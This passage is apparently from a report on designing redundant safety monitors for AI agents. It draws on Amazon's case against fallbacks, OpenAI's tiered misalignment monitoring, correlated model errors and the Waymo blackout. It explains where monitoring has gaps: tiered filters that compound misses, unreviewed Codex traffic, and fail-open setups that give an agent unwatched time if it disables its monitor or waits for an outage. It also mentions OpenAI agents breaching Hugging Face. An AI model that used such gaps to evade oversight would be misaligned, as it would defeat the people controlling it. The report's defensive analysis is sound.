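These figures depend heavily on the monitors making different mistakes. If two monitors missed exactly the same actions, the either-flags rule would still miss one a week. There is some evidence that dissimilar monitors do better. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly summary of research papers, describes an experiment in which Anthropic combined a language-model classifier with an *activation probe*, a small classifier that reads the internal activity of the monitored model. A nearly equal weighted average of their scores let through fewer attacks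 than either did alone. The summary attributes this to errors that were "somewhat uncorrelated", so the gain was probably smaller than the tenfold reduction in the table. Averaging is a compromise between the two voting rules. A very high score from one monitor can outweigh a slightly low score from the other, but a slightly high score from one is not enough.

Sharing the traffic also lets staff compare the monitors, which they can't do with an idle backup because it produces no verdicts. If the service divides its actions between the monitors at random, each should flag about 500 a week, and a monitor that flags none all day is almost certainly broken. If the service sends the same actions to each monitor, staff can compare the verdicts on each action.

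### Amazon's argument against fallbacks

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, makes a broader case against idle backups in an article by its engineer Jacob Gabrielson. He argues against *fallback*, in which a different mechanism achieves the same result when the normal one fails, and distinguishes it from *failover*, in which another copy of the same mechanism does the work. *Modes Considered Harmful* (2006), an essay for an internal Amazon blog, is an earlier version of the argument. Together, the two pieces rest on several premises, which apply to backup monitors to different degrees.

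Engineers can't easily test a fallback, because they have to reproduce the conditions of a real failure as well as the failure itself. Staff at a payment service could easily disconnect the primary monitor in a copy of the system, but they would find it much harder to imitate an afternoon when the cloud provider is overloaded, half the servers are restarting and every customer is retrying.

Another premise is that code that rarely runs stops working. *Modes Considered Harmful* gives the example of a program that sends messages to another service and writes them to disk only if that service is down. Six months after someone tests the disk-writing code, the disk may be nearly full, a configuration file may be missing, or a change elsewhere may have broken the code. AWS adds that by the time the fault appears, the engineers who wrote the code have probably forgotten how it works, so the repair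 takes longer.

Fallbacks also run when something else has already failed. Whatever stopped the other service may be affecting the sender too, and the fallback can make the problem worse. For instance, if the fallback fills the disk with saved messages, staff may spend the first part of the outage investigating the disk instead of the service that failed.

Amazon's most distinctive premise is that every fallback has a drawback. If the fallback were as good as the normal mechanism, engineers would use it all the time, so it must be slower, more expensive or worse in some other way. Both texts raise the question of why that drawback should be acceptable in an emergency if it isn't acceptable on an ordinary day.

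A fallback can also fail, so it makes a system failure less likely but not impossible. AWS reports that engineers usually gain more by making the main system more reliable than by building a fallback that rarely runs.

Its main evidence is an outage at Amazon's shop in about 2001. A new feature showed shipping speeds for every product, and some pages listed 25 products or more. The speeds were in a supply-chain database that couldn't handle so many requests, so engineers gave each web server a cache, a program that keeps copies of recent answers. They also wrote a fallback that made a server query the database directly if its cache failed.

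This worked for several months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, every web server queried the database, and the database locked up. The whole website went down because all the servers were waiting for the database. Amazon's warehouses depended on the same database, so they stopped work worldwide. Without the fallback, the only effect on customers would have been pages with no shipping speeds.

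A test that disabled one cache would have passed, because the database could serve one extra web server, and running the test more often wouldn't have helped. A backup monitor could fail in the same way if it shared computing hardware with the agents. When the primary monitor went down and the backup started reading all the traffic, it might slow down the agents, their users and anything else on that hardware.

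The outage is limited evidence about fallbacks in general. The article otherwise relies on Amazon's experience and gives no count of fallbacks that failed or worked. A fallback that took over for ten minutes without incident in 2005 would be much harder to remember than one that stopped every warehouse.

### Running both paths all the time

*Modes Considered Harmful* recommends removing the special case by having the program always write the message to disk and then try to send it. This is slower on average, but the program does the same thing whether or not something has failed, so a broken disk routine shows up at once. AWS generalises the idea by recommending that a service run both mechanisms continuously and treat both as valid, for instance by choosing at random which answer to use. If the service makes the duplicate requests all the time, a failure also adds no extra load. The AWS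 article argues that this arrangement is failover rather than fallback.

A hot standby monitor runs alongside the primary, but the service ignores its verdicts until the primary goes down, so nobody learns whether those verdicts could still stop a payment. The service has to act on them to test this continuously.

Choosing between two monitors' verdicts at random would put both monitors to real use, but the service would ignore one verdict each time. It would miss 10% of harmful actions, the same as with one monitor. The either-flags rule also puts both monitors to real use, but misses only 1% in the invented example.

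Amazon has other ways to avoid needing a fallback. It sends temporary credentials to programs on its rented servers in advance, and these stay valid for many hours, so the programs keep working if the delivery system fails for a while. The payment service could copy this by having its primary monitor approve routine payments the day before they are due. Some of Amazon's own monitoring programs reserve all the memory they will need when they start, so they never have to request more on a machine that is running out. Reserving hardware for a backup monitor would similarly protect it from a shortage during an outage.

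### Cost, overload and simpler backups

Running everything twice is expensive, which is a good answer to Amazon's question of why a drawback should be acceptable only in an emergency. Suppose a backup monitor costs $100 an hour to run. Using it only during six one-hour outages costs $600 a year, while running it all year costs $876,000. A company could sensibly accept the first bill and refuse the second. Customers might likewise tolerate a backup that raises too many false alarms if it ran only six hours a year. Amazon's objection is much stronger when the drawback takes effect immediately, as it did when the web servers overwhelmed the database.

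The cost of duplicating a monitor depends on its type. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a language-model classifier as capable as the model it watches can double the cost of running that model. Adding a second such classifier would raise the total by half. A probe adds almost no cost because it reads activations that the monitored model has already computed. Google DeepMind found that its probes detected misuse as well as or better than its language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

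A second monitor that takes little compute can still perform poorly. A standard type of probe trained on short inputs missed 99% of the harmful requests that attackers hid in long inputs, while DeepMind's best design missed 3%. A company that ran the standard probe beside its main classifier would have a backup on ordinary traffic but effectively none on long inputs.

When two monitors divide the traffic, each normally reads only half, but each needs enough capacity for all of it in case the other fails. If each can handle only 60% of peak traffic and one fails at the peak, the other receives 167% of what it can handle. Larger groups need less spare capacity. With n monitors, each must be able to take 1/(n − 1) of the traffic after one fails, so the group needs n/(n − 1) times the capacity required for peak traffic, or 200% for two monitors and 125% for five. Sending all the traffic to both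 of two monitors also requires 200%, but a failure then adds nothing to the other monitor's load.

A company may sometimes also want its backup to be simpler than the primary and different from it. AWS itself gives the example of an airport where the display boards fail and staff have to write the flights on whiteboards. The whiteboards are hard to read and keep up to date, and people make mistakes on them, but passengers still need to find their gates. A second set of electronic boards would be easier to read, but might well fail along with the first.

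The payment service's equivalent of a whiteboard could be a rule that holds every payment to a new recipient. The rule needs no language model, so much less could break, and a fault in the primary's model wouldn't affect it. The service couldn't enforce the rule all the time because doing so would hold up too many legitimate payments.

But a simple backup doesn't have to be idle. The service could apply the rule to every payment in the background, record what it would have held, and enforce it for one quiet hour a week. Staff would then know that the rule still works and can hold a payment. AWS accepts fallbacks when a company can't do without them, and likewise advises using them in live operation as often as possible.

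### Why a tiered monitor is not a redundant one

A system with several monitors may not have a backup. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a system of four automated layers followed by a human response, which the company uses on its own agents. NDTV Profit (2026) and Diario TI (2026), a Spanish-language technology site, explain what the layers do.

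| Layer | What it is | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes that look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity | Monitored traffic, with some exceptions |
| 1 | A model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools | Mainly what Layer 0 flags, plus traffic that skips Layer 0 |
| 2 | An investigating agent that can read the agent's whole history and run code to check evidence | What Layer 1 flags |
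| 3 | An automated investigation that compares the conversation with network logs and other records | Cases from sensitive workloads that have reached this stage |

The early layers use few resources and the later ones use many, so OpenAI puts most effort into the cases that look most suspicious. It sets the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts many false alarms, which the later layers should clear. But the later layers generally can't catch what Layer 0 misses, because it never reaches them.

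If Layer 0 catches 95% of harmful behaviour and Layer 1 catches 90% of what it receives, together they catch 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, which is less than either catches alone. These figures are illustrative because OpenAI's text gives no detection rates, as Diario TI points out. The total falls because a case goes forward only if each layer flags it in turn, which is another form of the both-flag rule. A further layer that also caught 90% would reduce the total to about 77%. If both of the original layers instead read everything, either could raise the alarm, and their mistakes were independent, they would catch 99.5%.

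A tiered system can use less computing power and raise fewer false alarms. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes a two-stage system at Anthropic that looks for attempts to misuse its models. A probe reads all the traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a second stage, where the probe and a classifier judge it together. This takes a fortieth of the computing power needed to run a classifier on everything. Anthropic refused 0.05% of ordinary requests, down from 0.38% under its earlier system, and testers found fewer serious weaknesses. A tiered monitor can therefore be more accurate than the system it replaces, but that doesn't mean one of its tiers would cover for another.

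If a silent fault stopped OpenAI's probes from flagging anything, Layer 1 would receive only the random 5% of unflagged traffic that OpenAI forwards as a check. The two layers together would then catch about 4.5% of harmful behaviour instead of 85.5%. The investigators in Layers 2 and 3 would have almost nothing to investigate, even if they were working perfectly.

Some workloads skip the first layer. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI sends traffic straight to Layer 1 from frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which its most advanced models learn by trial and reward, and from internal use of Codex. With the illustrative figures, Layer 1 would catch 90% of harmful behaviour in this traffic instead of 85.5%, because there are no earlier probes that could miss it. However, a larger model has to read all of that traffic, and OpenAI depends entirely on Layer 1 to start an investigation. Other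 workloads skip Layer 3, and for those the security investigator in Layer 2 can alert staff directly.

Traffic can also fail to reach any layer. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examined the version of the system that OpenAI used until 21 July, before the expansion. According to Diario TI, they found that about 10% of the Codex traffic due for monitoring may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The monitor didn't check the points at which an agent condensed its earlier work to free up space. Later checks, however good, couldn't have caught anything in that 10%.

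OpenAI also uses the word "layers" for safeguards that do back each other up. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training models inside sandboxes that restrict what they can do, within virtual machines that isolate them further, behind network barriers that cut off the internet. An agent has to get past all of these to reach the internet. If each of three barriers let through 10% of attempts, independently of the others, only 0.1% would succeed. Three monitoring tiers that each caught 90% would let about 27% through, because an attempt succeeds if any one tier misses it.

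The same tools could provide more redundancy if arranged differently. Layer 3 compares an agent's conversation with network logs, but only after earlier layers have flagged the case. A separate alarm that read every workload's network logs and could page staff without a flag might catch an agent reaching the internet even when the probes and the reviewer had both missed it.

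## When one cause disables both monitors

The estimates so far for paired monitors, including one double outage in 120 years, assume that the two monitors fail independently. In a *common-cause failure*, a single cause disables both at about the same time. For instance, a data centre may lose power, or an administrator may cancel an access key that both monitors use. Even if such causes are rare, they can account for most of the time that both monitors are down.

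### The beta factor

Engineers often describe these failures with the *beta factor* (β), the share of a unit's failures that also affect the other unit. Suppose the payment service has two backups, either of which could replace the primary monitor, and staff test both on the same day every four weeks. Each backup fails silently at the example's rate of 0.01 a week.

If the backups fail independently, the chance that both are broken at time t after a test is about rt × rt. NTNU's *Calculation of System Reliability Metrics*, a text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, averages this over the test interval:

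two independent backups ≈ (rT)²/3

With tests every four weeks, this comes to 0.05%, slightly more than 2% × 2%, or 0.04%, because both backups are most likely to be broken at the same point, just before the next test.

exida, a company that certifies safety equipment, gives a formula with a second term for common causes, which treats the pair as a single unit. In terms of β, it is:

two backups ≈ ((1 − β) × rT)²/3 + β × rT/2

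| Arrangement | Probability of failure on demand | One unprotected outage in |
|---|---|---|
| One backup | 2.0% | 8 years |
| Two backups, β = 20% | 0.43% | 38 years |
| Two backups, β = 10% | 0.24% | 69 years |
| Two backups, β = 1% | 0.07% | 230 years |
| Two backups, β = 0 | 0.05% | 310 years |

At a β of 10%, common causes contribute 0.20 of the 0.24 percentage points. The second backup is still worth having because it reduces the risk by a factor of eight, but the factor would be nearly 40 if the backups failed independently. A third backup would only reduce the total from 0.24% to 0.20%, because in this model a common cause disables every unit. *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, adjusts the common-cause term with a factor that depends on the number of units and how many must work.

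Staggering the tests helps more than adding a third backup would. If staff test one backup two weeks after the other, and check the other whenever they find one broken, they discover a shared fault after one week on average instead of two. The total then falls to about 0.13%. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* distinguishes sudden shocks from stresses that disable units one after another, such as rising temperature. A slowly filling disk is one such stress, and staggered tests give staff a better chance of finding the first failure before the second occurs.

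The 10% is an assumption. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) bases its beta factors on operating experience with industrial safety equipment. No AI company seems to have published comparable records for monitors.

### Causes shared with the primary monitor

A cause of failure matters more when the primary and a backup share it than when two backups do. If the primary has six outages a year and one in ten comes from a hosting failure that also stops the backup, that failure leaves the service unprotected 0.6 times a year. Outages that occur when the backup is already broken bring the total to 0.7 a year, about six times the earlier figure of 0.12.

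More testing can't reduce the 0.6, because the backup was working until the primary failed. The same assumption removes most of the advantage of running two monitors side by side. If one in ten outages disables both monitors, the service loses all monitoring about once in 20 months instead of once in 120 years.

### Joint misses

Two monitors can also fail together while both are running, if both pass the same harmful action. Suppose that each misses a share m of harmful actions, and let c be the correlation between their misses. The correlation is zero if the misses are unrelated and one if the monitors miss exactly the same actions. Then:

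both miss = m² + c × m × (1 − m)

If each monitor misses 10% of harmful actions, both miss the same action 1% of the time when their misses are independent, and 5.5% of the time when their misses have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, the second monitor catches only 45% of what the first misses, instead of 90%.

A joint outage ends when staff repair either monitor, but if both monitors miss an action, they may miss the same kind of action whenever it recurs. Anyone who discovers such an action can use it repeatedly, so the average miss rate may greatly understate the risk from a deliberate attack.

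The monitors' misses can be correlated even if they share no components. Suppose 90% of harmful actions are easy to recognise and each monitor misses 3% of them, while the other 10% are hard to recognise and each monitor misses 73% of them. Each monitor then misses 10% of harmful actions overall. Even if their mistakes are independent within each group, 5.4% of harmful actions get past both monitors, and almost all of these are in the hard group.

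### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several people write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority output. The method's promised reliability depends on the programs failing independently, an assumption Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

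Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers accepted a program only after it passed 200 randomly generated tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they had already checked extensively.

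Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply about 126 such tests. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

A program chosen at random failed on about 700 tests in a million, and both members of a random pair failed on about 13, so adding a second program reduced failures more than fiftyfold. If the programs had failed independently, both would have failed on only about 0.4 tests in a million. The actual figure was over 30 times that. The correlation between their failures was only about 0.02, but when failures are this rare, even a slight correlation produces far more joint failures than independence would.

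About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which researchers had already corrected in an earlier experiment. The common faults they examined first all involved programs from both universities, so the problem did not come from one university's teaching.

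The experiment covered one small problem, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper concluded that engineers can't assume the versions fail independently when they calculate the method's reliability, but it did not claim that the method never works.

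### Shared errors among language models

A company might buy its two monitors from different AI developers in the hope that they will fail more independently. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. The first covered 71 models and about 14,000 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On the second leaderboard, which covered 349 models and about 12,000 questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

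On the larger leaderboard, two models agreed on their errors about seven percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and about eight points more often if they had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers allowed for these factors. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

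A backup's usefulness depends on the joint miss rate, which is how often both monitors wrongly pass the same harmful action. These percentages do not measure that rate. The only wrong answer a monitor can give about a harmful action is "harmless", so two monitors that are both wrong always agree.

The measure in Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, comes closer to this. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

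similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two independent monitors that each miss 10% of harmful actions would give the same verdict on 82% of them. If each still misses 10% but 5.5% get past both, the monitors agree on 91%. The similarity is this 9-point increase divided by the largest possible increase, 18 points, which gives 0.5. For simple yes-or-no verdicts and equal miss rates, this measure is the same as the correlation c. The full version also uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

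Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. Some of the trend could come from errors in the answer key, because good models that give the same correct answer are then marked as making the same mistake.

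A monitor may also share errors with the agent it watches. Nine models judged answers from 39 others, without access to the correct answers, and all nine gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. This pattern remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. A company that uses the same model as agent and monitor should therefore expect the monitor to miss some of the agent's mistakes.

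*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The paper attributes the gap to correlated errors, though giving weak models the same weight as the best one can also lower a vote's accuracy.

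All 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of the questions, or about one in 60. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on only about one question in 33,000, even if each model had got half the questions wrong. The earlier *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found a similar pattern, with all 37 models failing on the same 160 of about 12,000 questions.

For legal questions, having one correct model doesn't help much if nobody knows which one it is. A monitoring service can avoid this problem with the either-flags rule, under which one correct monitor is enough.

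None of these studies tested safety monitors on agents' actions. They give good reason to doubt independence, but they don't supply a value of c for the payment service.

### What two monitors may share

A company can look for common causes by listing everything that its two monitors depend on.

| Shared element | Example of a shared failure | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | The data centre loses power, or the provider limits the company's requests | Joint outage |
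| Base model, from which developers built both monitors | Both misread instructions in a language that the model handles badly | Joint miss |
| Training data | The examples include large fraudulent payments but no series of small ones | Joint miss |
| Logs | Some of the agent's actions never reach the log | Joint miss |
| Written definition of forbidden behaviour | The definition covers new recipients but not a changed bank account for an old one | Joint miss |

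Some elements can cause both kinds of failure. If the supplier withdraws the base model, both monitors stop, and if the log stops entirely, both may wait for input that never arrives. Keys and settings can also cause both kinds, especially if one administrator can change them for both monitors in one step.

Running the two monitors on different models does not help if both read the same logs and those logs are missing. The gap in OpenAI's monitoring of Codex traffic was a failure of this kind. To avoid it, the second monitor needs its own record of what the agent did. If the agent makes payments, for example, the second monitor could check the bank's list of payments instead of the agent's activity log.

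A gap in the written definition is harder to avoid, because both monitors can follow the definition perfectly and still pass a harmful action. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project in which engineers wrote two specifications independently and found faults in them by comparing the two before anyone wrote the programs. In another project, one person wrote three versions in different specification languages, so they were independent only in their wording. A company could, as in the first project, ask two people to define forbidden payments separately and then investigate every case where their definitions give different results.

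### When the emergency overloads the backup

One cause can also create the need for a backup and overload it at the same time. In Amazon's 2001 outage, for example, many caches failed, which sent all their requests to one database. In December 2025, the people who assist Waymo's driverless taxis faced a similar overload.

On 20 December, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog. The company had introduced these confirmations early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages.

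According to Waymo's filing to California's utilities regulator (Waymo, 2026), some signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level and replies slowed, leaving some cars waiting at intersections. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Some of these stops had causes other than the backlog, such as congestion. Over 96% of all the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

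KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. That can be enough when cars need help at different times, but not when hundreds need it at once. A team that can answer 60 requests an hour can easily handle 30. If 90 arrive each hour, the backlog grows by 30 an hour, so after two hours a new request waits an hour behind 60 others, even though the team is working at full speed. A test with a single request the day before would not have revealed this problem.

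The next backup, a special Waymo hotline, was overloaded too. The city's dispatchers called it when stopped cars blocked emergency crews. They made 31 calls in about five hours and spent most of the time on hold, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. One ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo stopped it.

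The power cut also affected services and facilities that a backup might rely on. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that it knocked out mobile networks, and Waymo's own facilities lost power. Waymo nevertheless attributes the delays to the volume of requests. The city could not check this in detail because Waymo kept its full records of the stops confidential.

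Waiting for confirmation is a way of failing closed and is usually the cautious choice for one car at one intersection. But when many cars waited at once, they added to the congestion and obstructed emergency vehicles. The payment service could face a milder version of this problem if its primary monitor failed on the last day of the month and thousands of held payments reached a backup that could handle only a few hundred.

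Waymo's changes mostly reduce the demand for help. Its staff can now mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase. Waymo told the city that it had also improved staffing for major incidents, but KQED reports that the company could not say how many people it had added. For an automated backup, the comparable precautions are to reserve capacity for the busiest hour and to decide in advance which actions can wait.

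### Identical or different backups

The simplest backup is a second copy of the primary monitor. Amazon's engineers favour this approach. It works well for hardware, where units usually wear out at different times, but *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* warns that the same doesn't automatically hold for software design faults.

A backup monitor can be a copy of the original running somewhere else, or a different model running in the same place. Each protects against different failures.

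| Failure of the primary | Identical copy, same hosting | Identical copy, separate hosting | Different model and program, same hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server crashes | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| The hosting provider has an outage | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| An unusual input crashes the program | Not covered | Not covered | Probably covered |
| The monitor misses a harmful action | Not covered | Not covered | Sometimes covered |
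| The definition has a gap | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Hosting the backup monitor separately, with its own keys, is a better safeguard against both monitors going down at once than using a different model. A different model can reduce how often both monitors miss the same problem, but only if the backup reads the agents' actions while the primary monitor is running.

In the invented service, misses matter far more than outages. Its agents take ten harmful actions a week, or 520 a year, and a single monitor misses 52 of them. If each of the six outages lasts an hour, about 0.36 harmful actions a year would fall within them, and that is the most a backup could prevent by covering outages. Adding a different monitor that ran all the time, with the same miss rate and a correlation of 0.5 between the two monitors' misses, would reduce the misses from 52 to about 29. This comparison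 assumes that harmful actions are no more likely during an outage than at other times, which would be wrong if an agent could cause an outage or wait for one.

Using a different second monitor also has drawbacks. If either monitor can block a payment, adding a second with the same false-alarm rate and a correlation of 0.5 between false alarms raises the number of false alarms from 1,000 to about 1,500 a week. An identical copy that always gave the same verdict would add none. The second monitor may also be less accurate. If it misses 20% of harmful actions and the correlation between misses is still 0.5, 8% of harmful actions get past both monitors, which is only slightly better than the 10% that get past the primary alone.

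A second system also adds development and maintenance costs. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the cost of writing several independent programs has traditionally risen roughly in proportion to their number, but language models have made programs much cheaper to write. The versions may not be very independent, however, if the same language model writes them all. Kim and colleagues cite research in which a model's programs varied less than the human-written code it was trained on.

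Choosing the two best models from different companies may also give less protection than it appears to, since the most accurate models tend to make the most similar mistakes. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers create differences deliberately, by looking for causes that could disable several units and changing the design to remove them. A company could do the same by examining which actions its primary monitor misses and choosing a second monitor that detects them by other means. For example, checking bank details against earlier invoices might catch a fraud that a language model misses because the agent's explanation is convincing.

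The company can then measure the result. If it gives both monitors 200 known harmful actions and each misses 10%, both would be expected to miss about two of the same actions if their misses are independent, and about 11 if their misses have a correlation of 0.5. A few hundred cases are therefore enough to detect a serious overlap, at least for the kinds of action in the test.

The same method becomes impractical for extremely reliable systems. To show that both monitors miss fewer than one in a million harmful actions, the company would need to test them on about three million harmful examples without a single joint miss. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software requires.

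## Noticing a failure and acting in time

A backup monitor that works and shares no weakness with the primary can still act too late. A person or an automated system must notice the failure, decide what to do and stop the agents before they do harm.

### Five links and a deadline

A monitor prevents harm only if five conditions hold. It must be running on the *workload*, the particular job the agents are doing. It must detect the harmful behaviour. Its alert must reach a person or program that can act, that person or program must respond, and the response must stop the activity. If each condition holds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five hold together only 77% of the time.

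The chain also has a deadline:

detection delay + alert delay + response delay + stopping delay < time to harm

A monitor that isn't running on the workload never detects anything, so the sum is infinite however quickly the staff respond.

Suppose the bank sends each payment an hour after an agent submits it, and staff can cancel it until then. A second monitor reads the log every ten minutes. An alert takes two minutes to reach the engineer on call, who needs 15 minutes to examine the case and five to cancel the payment. This takes at most 32 minutes in total, so the money stays in the account. If the company switches to instant payments, the money leaves within a few seconds, before any engineer can respond. A monitor then has to approve each payment before it is sent.

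An engineer with a good average response time can still miss the deadline. If the engineer responds in five minutes on nine nights out of ten and in two hours on the tenth, the average is 16.5 minutes, but a harmful payment still gets out on one night in ten.

### How staff learn that a monitor has died

The simplest method is a *heartbeat*, a short message that the monitor sends at regular intervals. Another program raises an alarm when the messages stop. Designers have to choose how many missed messages count as a failure. Suppose the monitor sends one every ten seconds and the network loses 1% of them at random. An alarm after a single missed message would go off falsely about 86 times a day. An alarm after three in a row would go off falsely about three times a year, and would still detect a monitor that has stopped within 30 seconds. Real networks often lose many messages together, so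 the three-message alarm would go off falsely more often than this estimate.

A *watchdog timer* is a countdown, often in separate hardware, that a program must keep resetting. If the program hangs, the countdown reaches zero and the timer restarts the machine or puts it into a safe state. Unlike a heartbeat, a watchdog timer doesn't depend on a network. But both methods can miss a partial failure, because the part of the program that sends heartbeats or resets the timer may keep running after the part that reads the agents' actions has stopped.

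A *question-and-answer check* requires a correct reply within a time limit. For a monitor, the questions could be dummy actions, some plainly harmful and some plainly harmless. A monitor that approves every action would fail on the first harmful one. The questions should vary, because otherwise a monitor could pass the check by repeating stored answers.

These checks don't cover the route from the monitor to the staff. To test it, the monitor can send a test alert every hour along the same path as a real one, and a separate service can page somebody if the alert doesn't arrive. Without this test, staff who receive no alerts would normally assume that all is well, even if the route had broken. The separate service needs its own way of reaching staff, because a fault at the paging company would otherwise block both the monitor's alerts and the service's pages.

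| Fault | Heartbeat | Question-and-answer check | Scheduled test alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor's server crashes | Found | Found | Found |
| The monitor passes everything as harmless | Not found | Found | Not found |
| Alerts no longer reach staff | Not found | Not found | Found |
| The monitor misses one kind of fraud | Not found | Found only if a question covers it | Not found |
| Nobody attached a monitor to this workload | Not found | Not found | Not found |

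### Monitors that answer wrongly

A monitor that returns wrong verdicts still sends heartbeats and meets its time limits, so those checks don't reveal the fault. Staff can sometimes detect it from the number of flags. The payment service's monitor flags about 1,009 actions a week (nine harmful actions and 1,000 false alarms), or about six an hour. If traffic is steady, a two-hour gap between flags should occur by chance only about once in three years, so an alarm for such gaps would soon catch a monitor that had stopped flagging anything.

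Partial faults are much harder to see. Suppose an update leaves the monitor unable to recognise one kind of fraud, which accounts for two of the ten harmful actions a week. The weekly number of flags falls from about 1,009 to 1,007. But nearly all the flags are false alarms, and chance variation in their number moves the weekly total up or down by about 32. Staff would have to count flags for more than 20 years to be reasonably sure that anything had changed.

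### Switching over too early or too late

When heartbeats stop, the backup has to take over, but the missing heartbeats don't show what went wrong. An article for Red Hat, a software company, gives the example of somebody accidentally unplugging the network switch that carries the heartbeats. The active unit is still working, but the backup can no longer reach it and takes over. Both are now active, which engineers call *split-brain*. If both write to the same storage, they can corrupt it within milliseconds.

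One precaution is *fencing*, in which the standby has the unresponsive unit's power cut and restored before taking over its work. But a unit that is only busy may respond too slowly and lose its power. Its work then moves to another unit, which becomes overloaded and loses its power as well, and this repeats until a person intervenes. Red Hat suggests that the standby first try to contact several other machines. If they respond and the active unit doesn't respond on any connection, the standby takes over. If nothing responds, the standby itself is probably cut off and should wait. If the active unit responds on another connection, a person should decide.

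The danger of split-brain depends on what the monitors can do. Two monitors that can only block payments do little harm if both are active, apart from some extra false alarms. But if both can release payments that the service has held, they might send the same payment twice. It is therefore safer to let a backup block payments as soon as it starts, but release them only once staff know that the primary has stopped.

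A missed switchover leaves the service unprotected for the whole outage, while a false switchover to a block-only backup costs very little. At $100 an hour, three needless one-hour runs a year would cost $300. A company should therefore prefer a sensitive trigger for this kind of backup. The speed of the switch matters less, at least against harm that occurs at random. If a cold backup took five minutes to start in each of the six yearly outages, only about 0.03 harmful actions a year would occur before it started.

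### Failing closed or failing open

If no monitor is available, the service can fail closed and hold every action, or fail open and let every action through. During six one-hour outages a year, the payment service's agents would attempt about 3,600 actions, of which 0.36 would be harmful. Failing closed is therefore worthwhile if one harmful action costs more than 10,000 times as much as delaying a harmless one. If a delay costs ten cents, failing closed is worthwhile when a harmful action would cost more than $1,000.

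The calculation no longer holds if an agent can disable its monitor. If the system fails open, the agent gets an unwatched hour each time it disables the monitor. Failing closed removes this opportunity because the agent's own work stops too. The agent could still cause disruption. Stopping is also dangerous in some settings, as when Waymo's cars waited at dark traffic lights.

The company can treat actions differently during an outage. For example, it could hold large payments and payments to new recipients, but let a small monthly payment to a familiar supplier go through.

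### The July breach

In OpenAI's 2026 incidents, the process of noticing a failure and acting on it broke down at different steps. Nearly everything known about these incidents comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research investigated the July breach independently, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excludes both the early warnings and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the agents.

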